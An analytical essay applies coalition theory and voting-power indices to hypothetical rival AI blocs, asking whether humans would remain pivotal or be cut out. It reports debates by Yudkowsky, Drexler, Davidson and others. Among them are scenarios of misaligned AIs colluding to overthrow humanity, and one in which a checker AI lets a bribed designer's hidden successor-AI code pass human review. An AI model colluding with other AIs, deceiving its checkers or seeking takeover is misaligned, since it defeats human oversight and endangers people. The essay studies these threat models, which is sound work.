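# Coalition theory and the place of humans among rival AI blocs

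## Weights, quotas and what it means to be pivotal

Coalition theory is the part of game theory and political science that studies which alliances actors form when none of them can get its way alone, and how the partners divide what they win. Researchers usually apply it to parties in a parliament or states in a council, but it can also apply to a hypothetical future in which several AI blocs hold most of the power in the world. A bloc here is a group of AI systems that acts as one player, with whatever resources it controls. Suppose the blocs are of similar strength, none dominates, and humans keep a small share of the total. Whether the blocs need humans as partners, or can form every winning alliance without them, depends partly on the size of the human share, but also a good deal on how the rest of the power is distributed among the blocs.

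The arithmetic starts from each player's weight, meaning its share of whatever decides the outcome. In a parliament, weight is the number of seats. Among AI blocs, it is far less obvious what to count. Weight could mean armed force, computing power, ownership of wealth or legal authority, and each of these could give humans a different share. For example, humans might still own most companies on paper, and the law might still require their signature, while AI systems run nearly all the data centres. Humans would then hold a majority of the weight if it were measured by ownership, but very little if it were measured by computing power. So "humans hold 2 per cent" means little until we know what is being measured and whether the other players would give way to somebody who had more of it.

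The remaining terms are standard, and Napel's *Voting Power* (2017) defines them exactly. A coalition is any set of players, including a single player and, as a formality, the empty set. A coalition wins if its combined weight reaches the quota, which here is always more than half of the total, and otherwise loses. A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose if any one member left. A player is pivotal for a coalition that loses without that player and wins with it. A null player is never pivotal, and so belongs to no minimal winning coalition. Many writers call a null player a "dummy", but *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that, strictly, "dummy" also covers a dictator, who wins alone and without whom nobody wins. A null player can have weight. Luxembourg had one vote of 17 but was a null player under one of the Council's voting rules of 1958.

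### Two blocs of 49 and humans with 2

Suppose two AI blocs, A and B, have 49 units of weight each, the humans have 2, and a coalition needs more than 50 to win. Of the eight possible coalitions, the empty one and the three with a single member lose. The other four win: A and B together have 98, either bloc with the humans has 51, and all three have 100. The three pairs are minimal winning coalitions, but the coalition of all three is not, because any member could leave and the other two would still have a majority.

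With weights of 49, 49 and 2, any two players can win together and no player can win alone. The weights don't otherwise affect who can beat whom, so giving each player one vote and setting the quota at two would produce the same game. Napel gives the example of a council whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Each member needs exactly one ally, and either of the others will do.

A power index turns this observation into a number. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the best-known one in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Picture the players joining a coalition one after another. At some point in the queue the running total passes the quota, and the player who carries it past is the pivotal one. The Shapley–Shubik index of player i is the share of all possible orderings in which i has that place:

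**Shapley–Shubik index of i = (orderings in which i is pivotal) ÷ n!**

Here n is the number of players and n! (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) is the number of ways to line them up, so three players can line up in six ways.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal player |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, humans | 49, 98, 100 | B |
| A, humans, B | 49, 51, 100 | humans |
| B, A, humans | 49, 98, 100 | A |
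| B, humans, A | 49, 51, 100 | humans |
| humans, A, B | 2, 51, 100 | A |
| humans, B, A | 2, 51, 100 | B |

Each player is pivotal in two of the six orderings, so each scores one third on the index, even though the humans have only a fiftieth of the weight. The humans are pivotal only in the two orderings where they join after one bloc and before the other. If both blocs join before them, the majority is already complete.

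A formula gives the same figure without listing every ordering. Each losing coalition of s members that would win if i joined adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to i's score, which is the share of orderings in which exactly those s members come before i. The humans can make two such coalitions win, A alone and B alone. Each adds 1/6, so the humans' score is again one third.

The index assumes that all orderings are equally likely. Napel gives the usual reason for thinking in orderings, which is that the keenest supporters of a plan sign up first. The pivotal player is then the least keen of those whose support the plan requires, and the others have to offer that player concessions. Treating all orderings as equally likely reflects having no information about who will be keen on what.

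John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published a different count in 1965. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that votes should have equal worth, and he wanted to know whether legislatures could comply by giving their members unequal numbers of votes. He ignored the order of joining and counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result by changing sides. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, show that the geneticist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same idea in 1946, to general indifference. They also show that Banzhaf's first article disclaimed any assumption about how likely the various combinations were, and that he supplied one only later. In its modern form the index is a probability:

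**Banzhaf index of i = (coalitions of the other players that i turns from losing to winning) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹**

The divisor is the number of coalitions that the other players can form. Dividing by it treats these coalitions as equally likely, as if each player independently tossed a fair coin to decide whether to join. In the example, the other two players can form four coalitions: the empty coalition, A alone, B alone, and A with B. The humans turn A alone and B alone into winning coalitions, so they score 2/4, or one half. By the same count, A and B also score one half each.

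These three scores of one half add up to more than one because more than one player can be decisive at once. To compare them with the Shapley–Shubik index, people often divide each score by the total, which gives each player one third. Under the coin-tossing assumption, a player's chance of getting the outcome it wants is one half plus half its raw Banzhaf score. That chance is three quarters for the humans and one half for a null player, which gets its way only by luck.

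### A shift of two points

If two units of weight move from B to A, the blocs have 51 and 47, and the humans still have 2. A can now win alone, so it is pivotal in all six orderings and is the only minimal winning coalition. The humans and B both score zero on both indices, even though B has almost half of the weight. *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) uses the established term "dictator" for a player in A's position.

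With weights of 50 for A, 48 for B and 2 for the humans, A falls just short of a majority, but no coalition can win without it, which makes A a veto player. B and the humans are now interchangeable, because either can give A a majority and the two of them together reach only 50.

| Weights of A, B and humans | Minimal winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | any two players | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
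| 50, 48, 2 | A with B; A with humans | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 51, 47, 2 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The two indices differ in the middle row, where the humans have a sixth of the total on the first and, after dividing by the sum, a fifth on the second. Such gaps are normal, and in games with weights and a quota they never reverse the ranking of two players. The argument about humans and AI blocs doesn't depend on this difference. It depends on the humans' power falling from a third to zero while their share of the weight stays the same.

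The question is whether every bloc is likely to fall short of the quota, so that a small partner can fill the gap, or whether one is likely to reach it without humans. In a footnote about shareholders, Shapley and Shubik observed that when there are two large holders of equal size, the small holders have more power per share than the large ones. They took this as a sign that the situation is "highly unstable". In the example, the humans have over 24 times as much power per unit of weight as either bloc. Shapley and Shubik don't explain the instability in the footnote, but a plausible reason is that a bloc that grows from 49 to 51 goes from a third of the power to all of it, which gives it a very strong incentive to acquire those two units.

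### What a score of one third means

Even if the favourable world comes about, the humans' one third does not necessarily mean that they will get a third of whatever there is to get. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) distinguishes two meanings of power. One is influence, the chance that a player's choice decides whether something happens. The other is the share of a fixed prize that a player can expect when the winners divide it. Banzhaf's count measures influence, while Shapley and Shubik had the share of the prize in mind.

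If blocs and humans are dividing energy supplies, there is a prize to share, but if they are deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment, there is nothing to divide, and everybody lives with the result, including those who voted against it. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions are of the second kind. Banzhaf had already complained that the Shapley–Shubik index treats legislators as players trying to maximise their winnings.

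Even where there is a prize, the forecast has weak support. The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the Shapley value, which Shapley derived from a few conditions that he thought a reasonable theory of bargaining should meet. He had no such theory, and Felsenthal and Machover find no compelling and realistic one for more than two players. The prize reading also assumes that the partners can make binding agreements before they act, which is a much stronger assumption for humans and AI blocs than for a council backed by a treaty.

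### Fixed rules and their absence

Shapley, Shubik and Banzhaf built their indices for voting bodies where the weights and quota are written down and the losers accept the count. Even in that setting, the indices are poor predictors. Napel says they may help little in forecasting a particular vote, because interests, friendships and bargaining skill can outweigh the effect of the rule. Felsenthal and Machover regard them mainly as tools for designing constitutions. They also offer a defence that bears on the distant future, arguing that when one knows nothing about what the players will want, treating all divisions of the vote as equally likely is the best estimate available. That is reasonable for a council whose voting rule is known, even if its future disputes are not, but with AI blocs the rule is unknown too. No treaty establishes that 51 per cent of the computing power beats 49, and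 in a conflict the bloc with the larger share might well not prevail.

Another problem with the coin-tossing assumption is that it excludes any tendency of players to agree. In the 49–49–2 world, the humans are decisive only when A and B take opposite sides, which happens half the time if each bloc decides by an independent coin toss. If the blocs agreed nine times in ten, the humans' chance of being decisive would drop to one tenth, even with the same weights.

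The example treats each bloc as a single player and, generously, does the same for humanity. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn that regrouping the players changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not comparable. If the humans split into two camps with one unit each, and one camp backs A while the other backs B, both sides stop at 50 and neither wins.

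A single list of weights may also be too simple. Many real rules impose several requirements at once, such as majorities in two chambers, and Kurz notes that any yes-or-no rule of this general type can be written as a combination of weighted rules, all of which a coalition must satisfy. Adding a requirement can give power to a player who has none under a single list. Suppose A, B and the humans hold 51, 47 and 2 percent of computing power, as in the bad case, but 20, 20 and 60 percent of ownership, and a coalition needs more than half of both. A and B together now lack the ownership, and B and the humans lack the computing power. The only minimal winning coalition is A with the humans, whose score on the Shapley–Shubik index rises from zero to one half. If A can ignore ownership, however, only the computing requirement remains and the humans' score returns to zero.

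## The case that humans would be pivotal

With weights of 49, 49 and 2, each bloc needs one partner for a majority, and the humans can fill that role as well as the other bloc can. People who expect humans to keep some influence add that the blocs would often prefer the humans. Georg Simmel, one of the founders of German sociology, described this kind of position in his *Soziologie* of 1908. He called its holder the *tertius gaudens*, the third party who profits from a quarrel between two others. Sometimes the third party gains because the rivals are too busy with each other to stop it, and sometimes because one rival courts it to hurt the other. It needs very little strength, since it only has to tip the balance, and Simmel explained the influence of small parties in parliaments this way. He also saw that the advantage disappears once the two rivals come to terms.

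### Why the weakest player is a wanted partner

In 1956 the American sociologist Theodore Caplow turned the idea into a theory with definite predictions for groups of three. Shelly's *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions* lists the theory's four assumptions. A stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to. Each member would rather control two others than one, and one rather than none. Allies add their strengths together. If a strong member tries to force a weaker one into a bad alliance, the threatened members will form a better one against it.

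One of Caplow's eight types of group has two equally strong members and a weaker third, as with the two blocs and the humans. The table shows how many other players each one would control under each alliance.

| Alliance | A controls | B controls | Humans control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with humans | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B with humans | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The blocs gain nothing by allying with each other, because each already controls the humans and neither would control the other. A bloc that allies with the humans controls them as the stronger partner and controls its rival through their joint strength. Caplow therefore predicts that one of the blocs will ally with the humans. When all three players differ in strength but no one outweighs the other two together, the same reasoning leads him to expect only alliances that include the weakest player. The middle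 player can control the strongest by allying with the weakest, and the strongest has to seek an alliance with the weakest to prevent that.

The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested these predictions in 1957 with a simple board game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the version used in the same series of experiments. Three students raced counters along a path. The experimenter threw one die for all of them, and each student moved that number times their own weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, a throw of five moved them 20, 15 and 10 spaces. Any two players could merge their counters and move by the sum of their weights if they first agreed how to divide a prize of 100 points. They could not break the alliance before the game ended. The strongest player was sure to win if nobody allied, but any pair could beat the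 third player. The students soon noticed that the weights and alliances determined the winner, and they mostly stopped moving the counters.

Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict*, gives Vinacke and Arkoff's counts for the 4–3–2 game. The two weaker players allied 59 times, the strongest and the weakest 20 times, and the two strongest 9 times. The weakest player was in 79 of the 88 alliances, or 90 per cent. That total would fit thirty groups playing this version three times each and failing to form a pair twice, and Vinacke and Gullickson report thirty male college groups for the series. Because the same groups played repeatedly, the 88 alliances are much weaker evidence than alliances from 88 separate groups would be. Still, Shelly reports that the results matched Caplow's predictions in all the patterns except the two where one player could win alone. In those, a fair number of students formed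 alliances that gained them little or nothing.

One plausible reason for the weakest player's popularity is that its ally keeps more of the prize. If allies divide the prize in proportion to their weights, the middle player gets 60 points with the weakest and 43 with the strongest. The weakest gets 40 with the middle player and 33 with the strongest, so the middle and weakest players do best with each other. Among the blocs the difference would be far larger. Bloc A would keep 96 per cent of the prize in an alliance with the humans and 50 per cent in one with B, though the humans might well ask for more than the remaining 4 per cent.

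Cole tested this explanation by fixing the division in advance, in a game where three players attacked one another and any alliance decided the outcome. The two weakest players formed 147 of the 153 alliances when the rules divided the prize in proportion to strength, but only 75 of 145 when the rules divided it equally. The share a partner would take clearly affects the choice of ally, although Cole noted that the preference for the weakest was much stronger under the fixed proportional rule than in Vinacke and Arkoff's game, where players bargained freely. He concluded that Vinacke and Arkoff's players had not based their choices on a firm expectation of proportional shares.

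Another explanation, which helps the case less, is that the students saw differences in power that did not exist, as the psychologists Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood argued in 1960. By the Shapley–Shubik index, all three players in the 4–3–2 game are equally powerful, and a player who understood this would have no reason to expect the one with the smallest weight to accept a smaller share. Shelly describes a later experiment in which Vinacke and three colleagues explained the real distribution of power to the players. Overall, the players' choices didn't change, but those who understood the explanation best moved towards forming all three pairs equally often. AI blocs would presumably understand it at least as well. If all three pairs were equally likely, the humans would lose their special appeal but would still be in the winning pair two times out of three, as often as either bloc.

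The preference for a weak partner also depends on a bare majority being enough to win. Jerome Chertkoff had players form alliances in a simulated party convention, where the winning candidate still had to face an election, and he varied the candidates' chances in that election. Shelly reports that raising the strongest player's chances made that player the desired partner. A bloc that expects to fight after forming its alliance may reason the same way. If 51 units against 49 give it only a slightly better than even chance of winning, the humans' two units are worth much less to it than they would be in a vote.

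The character of the players matters too. Vinacke and Gullickson found that in 93 per cent of groups of male students, every 4–3–2 game ended with two players allied against the third. The figure was 63 per cent for female students and 10 per cent for children aged seven and eight, who more often formed no alliance or shared the prize among all three. So "two against one" is a habit of players who care mainly about winning, and the case depends on AI blocs being players of that kind.

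### The Free Democrats in West Germany

The Free Democratic Party of West Germany is one of the best real-world examples of a small kingmaker. From 1949 to 1987 it never won more than 12.8 per cent of the vote in a federal election, and in 1969 it won 5.8 per cent, just above the 5 per cent a party generally needed to enter parliament. Yet it was in government for about 32 of the 41 years from 1949 to reunification in 1990, longer than the Christian Democrats, who were usually the largest group in parliament but governed for about 28.

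After the election of 1980, the Christian Democrats had 226 seats, the Social Democrats 218 and the Free Democrats 53, and a majority required 249. Any two of the three could therefore govern, so each had a Shapley–Shubik score of one third, although the Free Democrats had won only 10.6 per cent of the vote. They had governed with the Social Democrats since 1969. In September 1982, after a long dispute over the budget and economic policy, their ministers resigned. On 1 October, most of their deputies helped the Christian Democrats replace Chancellor Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl without an election.

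The party's history also shows both ways a kingmaker can lose its position. In 1957 the Christian Democrats won a majority of seats by themselves, and the Free Democrats, with 7.7 per cent of the vote, spent the next four years in opposition. From 1966 to 1969 the two large parties governed together, and the Free Democrats were the only opposition party in parliament.

The German case resembles the AI one in its arithmetic, but the large parties had a reason to avoid each other that AI blocs may lack. They had to compete at the next election, and it is hard for a party to campaign against a rival it governs with. They also accepted the vote count, and Schmidt left office when Kohl had more votes than the constitution required.

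### Why AI blocs might not unite

Applying this reasoning to AI requires explaining why the blocs would stay apart, and the usual explanation starts from their goals. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If several AIs become misaligned through separate training accidents, there is little reason to expect their goals to match, so a bloc may lose as much if a rival wins as if humans win. It may also have more to fear from the rival, because the rival is stronger than the humans.

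Martin Shubik, the co-author of the power index, studied a game that shows how this could protect a weak player. In Cole's account, three duellists have an 80, a 70 and a 60 per cent chance of killing whomever they shoot at. Each aims at the opponent who threatens it most, so the two weaker duellists aim at the strongest, and the strongest aims at the second. If all three fire at once, the strongest has a 12 per cent chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.4) and the second has a 20 per cent chance, while the weakest is certain to survive the first round. If only one of the others survives, the weakest becomes its target. Two blocs might likewise leave the humans alone, but only while each sees the other as the greater threat.

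A more hopeful version of the argument supposes that some of the AIs are partly aligned but flawed in different ways. One might want to preserve humanity but abolish pleasure, while another wants to preserve humanity and increase pleasure. They could agree to preserve humanity and leave its pleasure as it is. Defenders of this view expect such AIs to unite around human interests, which their goals have in common, while the fully misaligned AIs would be united only by common enemies. These defenders cite the Second World War, in which the democracies were natural allies and Germany and Japan were allies of convenience. But the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and a common enemy was enough to keep it allied with the democracies until the war was won.

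Humans could also be protected without being pivotal. A coalition of partly aligned AIs might look after humans because it wants to, even if their weight made no difference to its victory. That would be a good outcome for humans, but it would depend on the AIs' values, and humans would have no way to insist on it. Humans who could decide which bloc won would still have little bargaining power if only one bloc were friendly, because they could hardly threaten to join the other.

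Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes the common assumption that several superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude. He lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, a plan that still works if some refuse to join, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated dealings in which each can observe the others, and common knowledge of all this. The opposite conditions make collusion harder, and developers can create many of them by using differently trained systems, assigning some to find faults in the others' answers, and restricting what information passes between them. Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion. Refuting him would require showing that none could, and he says he has never seen an explicit argument for that.

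Variety among AIs makes a plot harder to keep secret. Suppose a plot involves twenty AIs, each has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting it, and a single report is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that the plot stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If all twenty are copies that always decide alike, it is 95 per cent. AIs from different companies would probably fall in between, because the companies use similar methods and data.

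Drexler had in mind AIs that answer questions inside a system designed by people, and his list is less encouraging when applied to independent blocs. They would be few, could communicate freely and would deal with each other repeatedly. One item still favours the humans if there are exactly two blocs of nearly equal weight. An alliance between them fails if either refuses, so the humans need to win over only one.

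### A human group as the better partner

The most direct version of the argument comes from the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). The post reposts an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, about a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AIs take over the world. Lukas Finnveden, who studies AI risk, suggested that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single faction that sided with the humans could inform on all the rest, and humans could openly offer it a deal.

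Davidson conceded that AIs would probably find ways to communicate, but he saw no reason why they should communicate better with each other than with humans, and he thought that humans could back their offers with the law. A few people with enough resources could make such an offer without the agreement of all humanity. A small share of the world's resources might be enough if the AI cared less about each further gain, because that share would give it most of what it wanted. Finnveden agreed about that kind of AI, but he was thinking of AIs that wanted a large amount of resources, and he doubted that humans would credibly offer them a large part of the future.

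A commenter called GideonF gave a numerical example of such an offer. Suppose three misaligned AIs could together defeat humanity and take a third of the future each. One of them might do better by using humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for 80 per cent of the future. If the joint takeover is certain to succeed and a loser gets nothing, the human offer is better whenever the chance that the AI wins and the humans keep their promise exceeds 42 per cent (one third divided by 0.8). With only two AIs, which would otherwise get half each, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent.

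Whether an alliance with humans could reach those odds depends on how much weight the humans bring. If an AI with 33 per cent of the weight joins humans with 2 per cent, their rivals hold 65 per cent, and a generous offer will not make up for that. If the humans still held 40 per cent, the two partners would have a clear majority. GideonF's argument therefore works best early, while people still control much of the world's wealth and infrastructure. GideonF presented it only as a possibility.

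### What the case requires

For humans to be pivotal, the blocs, or the camps they form, have to be nearly equal. Three equal blocs would not meet this condition, because any two would have a majority without the humans. Kokotajlo doubts that even a rough balance would last. He expects companies to merge or be driven out of business, and thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for the others to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was speeding up its own development, though at least one of them would also need an aligned AI. Davidson replied that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, in which case a six-month lead might not be decisive.

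The humans must also be able to take their share to either side. A member of parliament can vote for any chancellor, but the humans can't easily hand B a data centre that is in A's territory and run by A's systems, even if they legally own it. If one of the humans' two units is tied to A like this, A effectively has 50 and the humans' score on the Shapley–Shubik index falls to a sixth, as it did when A had 50 units of its own. The same problem limits Davidson's idea that a few people could make the deal, since a group with only half of the human weight would leave either bloc just short of a majority.

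Finally, the partners have to believe each other. The experiments offer little evidence on this, because in Vinacke and Arkoff's game the rules held allies to their agreement. When Cole's players had to rely on trust, they tended to play without forming an alliance. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis argued that humans could neither verify nor enforce a superintelligence's promise, so it would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. The bloc would also doubt the humans, because humans who can support either side can also withdraw that support. The Free Democrats, for example, left their coalition with the Social Democrats after almost thirteen years in government together.

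## The case that humans would be dispensable

The opposing view is that each bloc would do better to partner with another bloc than with humans. Rivals with incompatible goals can still agree to take what a weaker party holds and divide it. Proponents of this view think that superintelligent AIs (AIs far more capable than any human) could make and keep such an agreement, and that humans would have no way to join it.

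### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

The best-known statement of the view is point 34 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the problem, and published the list on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. Point 34 is one sentence long. In MIRI's copy of the list, it describes a world of twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. Yudkowsky claims that the natural equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that nobody can gain by leaving, is one where "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". His only reason, given in brackets, is that humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences.

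AIs conspiring to overthrow humanity would need to trust one another, because an AI that helps gains little if its partners then refuse to share. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could work out from another's code how it would behave, and cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. Humans can't make that check, so an AI has nothing to gain by being trustworthy towards them.

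Point 35 gives an example. Suppose humans ask one AI to design microscopic machines and a second AI to check the design. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both gain at the humans' expense, though neither cares about the other's goal. Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who doubt that AIs could bind themselves like this. In that version, the designer hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. Unlike the humans, a superhuman checker can see what the hidden code would do.

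Having little weight doesn't by itself make humans dispensable. If each of the twenty AIs has 4.9 units of weight and the humans have 2, ten AIs reach 49 and lose, but ten AIs with the humans reach 51 and win. Any eleven of the 21 players can therefore win, and the humans score 1/21 on the Shapley–Shubik index, the same as each AI. An alliance of all twenty AIs is also much larger than it needs to be, since eleven could win without the other nine and divide the prize among fewer members. So the case needs a reason for leaving out humans that doesn't apply equally to those nine AIs.

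### An alliance by ordinary bargaining

The essay *A Common-Sense Case for Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* treats Yudkowsky's reasoning as plausible but unnecessary. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The essay is aimed at people who hope to control several misaligned AIs by setting them against each other, for instance by having one supervise another.

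The essay begins with its more exotic arguments. One is that reasoners think more alike as they improve, so superintelligences could predict each other without communicating. The essay compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like the liar, though the other two didn't mean to betray him.

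The common-sense argument drops all of this and assumes only that AIs can talk to each other faster, more often and with better understanding than they can talk to humans. Suppose the humans offer bloc A their help against bloc B in return for protection. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A takes the offer seriously, because defeating B would be worth a great deal and the humans ask for little.
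2. Before A next meets the humans, it negotiates with B many times about other matters. In one of these talks it hints that the humans dislike B, because the hint wins it a small advantage.
3. B becomes suspicious and prepares for a trap. The humans' help is now worth less to A. After a few more hints, B understands the whole plan.
4. B makes a counter-offer. It knows what A wants and can pay with concessions in their other disputes, which the humans can't match.
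5. A accepts, and the two blocs cut the humans out.

According to the essay, humans lose even if one AI bloc goes on hating another, because the blocs settle most things at meetings humans don't attend. A human offer may also be attractive and still too small to matter. Two extra paperclips today are worth something to an AI that wants paperclips, but not much if it is negotiating over a galaxy and could gain another star system by covering for a rival. The essay's main illustration is a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. A commenter objected that such powers mostly fought each other and that some tribes fared much better than others.

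Frequent contact does not always turn insiders against outsiders, however. Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, pointed out to Yudkowsky on Twitter that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers can't casually exterminate everybody else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that many wouldn't, but said nobody has solved the problem of building an AI with that attitude. His reply depends on the AIs being powerful and indifferent to humans, so communication alone doesn't explain why they would exclude humans.

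The fourth step also assumes that A believes B, since A would have only B's word that it will make the promised concession after the humans are gone. The essay's answer is that humans sometimes keep international treaties, so superintelligences surely could. That is reasonable, but human treaties often fail, and a bloc that expects to be destroyed if its partner cheats will want better assurance than most treaties give.

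Another commenter objected that companies don't build software this way. A typical service receives a request with only the details it needs, answers, and forgets the exchange. An AI in that position might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching, so it would have little chance to conspire. This is a good objection to the idea of alliances among AIs that people run as services, but a bloc that controls resources and negotiates with rivals for years must remember its agreements.

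### Weight, reliability and cost

People who argue that AIs would exclude humans give three reasons, often without separating them: humans contribute too little to a coalition, they are unreliable partners, and including them would burden or endanger any coalition. Different facts would undermine each reason.

The argument from weight appears most plainly in a defence of point 34. A reader of the list asked whether AIs that had developed under human laws might go on obeying them. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered with several scenarios. In one, the AIs' combined power comes to exceed humanity's, and they agree to side with equally capable agents against weaker ones. Eight years of peace in a human economy would make no difference, because the AIs could negotiate a new legal code once the humans were dead. In another, a single AI discovers a technology that can kill all humans but not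 its rivals, uses it, and then goes on competing or collaborating with the other AIs. That scenario requires no alliance. The humans' ability to tip the balance between two blocs would help them only if some other bloc valued their support enough to defend them.

The common-sense essay doesn't rely on human weakness in the same way, because its weaker parties hold resources that the stronger ones want. Those resources could give the blocs a reason to recruit humans or to rob them, and the essay argues that the blocs would choose robbery.

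Yudkowsky's point 34 rests on reliability, which can fail in two ways. If humans can't check an AI's promises, they have a reason to refuse an alliance, but the AI doesn't, since a partner who is easy to cheat may be quite useful until the fighting is over. The AI has a reason to stay away only if it can't count on the humans to deliver. The common-sense essay also includes this second problem, noting that an AI can't know how every human would behave. Humans allied with an AI that can cheat them may still decide who wins, but they will probably get nothing for it.

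The same defender of point 34 described how a pledge might exclude humans by its own terms. An AI could bind itself never to use a decisive weapon against anyone who can inspect its code and has made the same pledge. Other AIs could meet both conditions, but humans could meet neither. An AI would have little reason to extend the pledge to humans, because a promise humans can't verify wouldn't change how they treat the AI.

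When D'Angelo asked why an AI would want to kill people, Yudkowsky said that humans might build another superintelligence to compete with it, that the AI might want projects so large that they boil the oceans, and that it could use the atoms in human bodies. D'Angelo thought it would be easier to stop people from building rivals than to kill everyone. Another participant, David Xu, replied that when one side is much stronger, killing an opponent is the easiest way to stop it. D'Angelo answered that humans aren't a single opponent. He said he might kill an ant in his house, but he wouldn't hunt down every ant outside.

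The common-sense essay's version of the cost argument is that each additional party to a deal leaves less for the rest. That is true, but it applies equally to the nine AIs that an alliance of eleven doesn't need. Any of the AIs could also build a new competitor, so that risk isn't unique to humans. Humans might still differ because the AIs could check each other's promises not to build one, but not the humans' promises. If so, the cost argument depends on the argument from reliability.

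Excluding humans may also leave the blocs worse off than bargaining with them. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that many social scientists regard war as more wasteful and riskier than trade between rational, well-informed parties who are able to negotiate, even when their goals have nothing in common, and that economists routinely model people this way. Suppose two blocs were certain to seize the humans' 2 units of weight but would lose half a unit in the fight, for a net gain of 1.5. If the humans instead handed over 1.6 and kept 0.4, both sides would be better off than after a war. However, the humans could never keep more than the half unit that the blocs would lose in a war, and they would get peace but no say in decisions. The blocs would also have to believe that the humans wouldn't use what they kept to build a rival.

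### Whether smarter parties must cooperate

Yudkowsky defended the equilibrium in a discussion of Drexler's proposal for preventing collusion. He argued that if twenty entities are much smarter than you and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can make them betray each other. They could cooperate without an ingenious trick, since each could estimate how the others are likely to think and cooperate whenever it expects enough cooperation from them.

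Drexler replied that this was not an argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a theorem. He cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had asked for explicit assumptions because worries about collusion were leading people to reject otherwise promising ideas. Christiano does take the risks of AI seriously, and his reply to Yudkowsky's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, begins by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

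Yudkowsky said that nobody should expect a formal proof, because some possible set of twenty superintelligences surely contains a traitor, just as some possible superintelligence believes that 222 plus 222 is 555. He said the harder question is which of these minds people can produce with current training methods. He granted that developers might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how such AIs would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler has denied that his argument assumes any limit on intelligence. The two were partly defending different claims, since Drexler's was about what careful design could achieve and Yudkowsky's was about what will probably happen.

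One critic of Yudkowsky in the same discussion argued that AIs with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, because each wants the whole universe and whatever one gains another loses. Yudkowsky answered that AIs with dissimilar goals can still gain by cooperating, as long as their goals aren't exact opposites. Another participant supported him with a simple example in which humans can shut down two AIs unless the AIs ally. The table adds the humans' payoff, which the critic said the example had left out.

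| Who gets the universe | A | B | Humans | A and B together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If A and B defeat the humans and then toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of one half. Both get nothing if the humans win, so they have a reason to cooperate. But the payoffs to A, B and the humans add up to the same total in every outcome, and A could just as well ally with the humans against B.

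If any two of the three can win and divide the prize as they like, no alliance is safe from a better offer. When A and B split the prize equally, the humans can offer A 60 per cent and keep 40. B can then offer the humans half, and the offers can continue indefinitely. No division can satisfy every pair, because each pair would need the whole prize between its members, and the three pairs' totals would have to add up to three prizes. Each player belongs to two pairs, so adding the totals counts each share twice and gives only two prizes.

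So the gains from cooperation don't show that the AIs would choose each other. Yudkowsky also needs his claim that AIs can predict each other and humans can't predict them. The critic considered this an extra assumption, and added that if AIs were so much better at prediction, humans would probably have little power by then anyway. A reader who agreed with point 34 still thought it was too short and wouldn't convince anyone who wasn't already persuaded.

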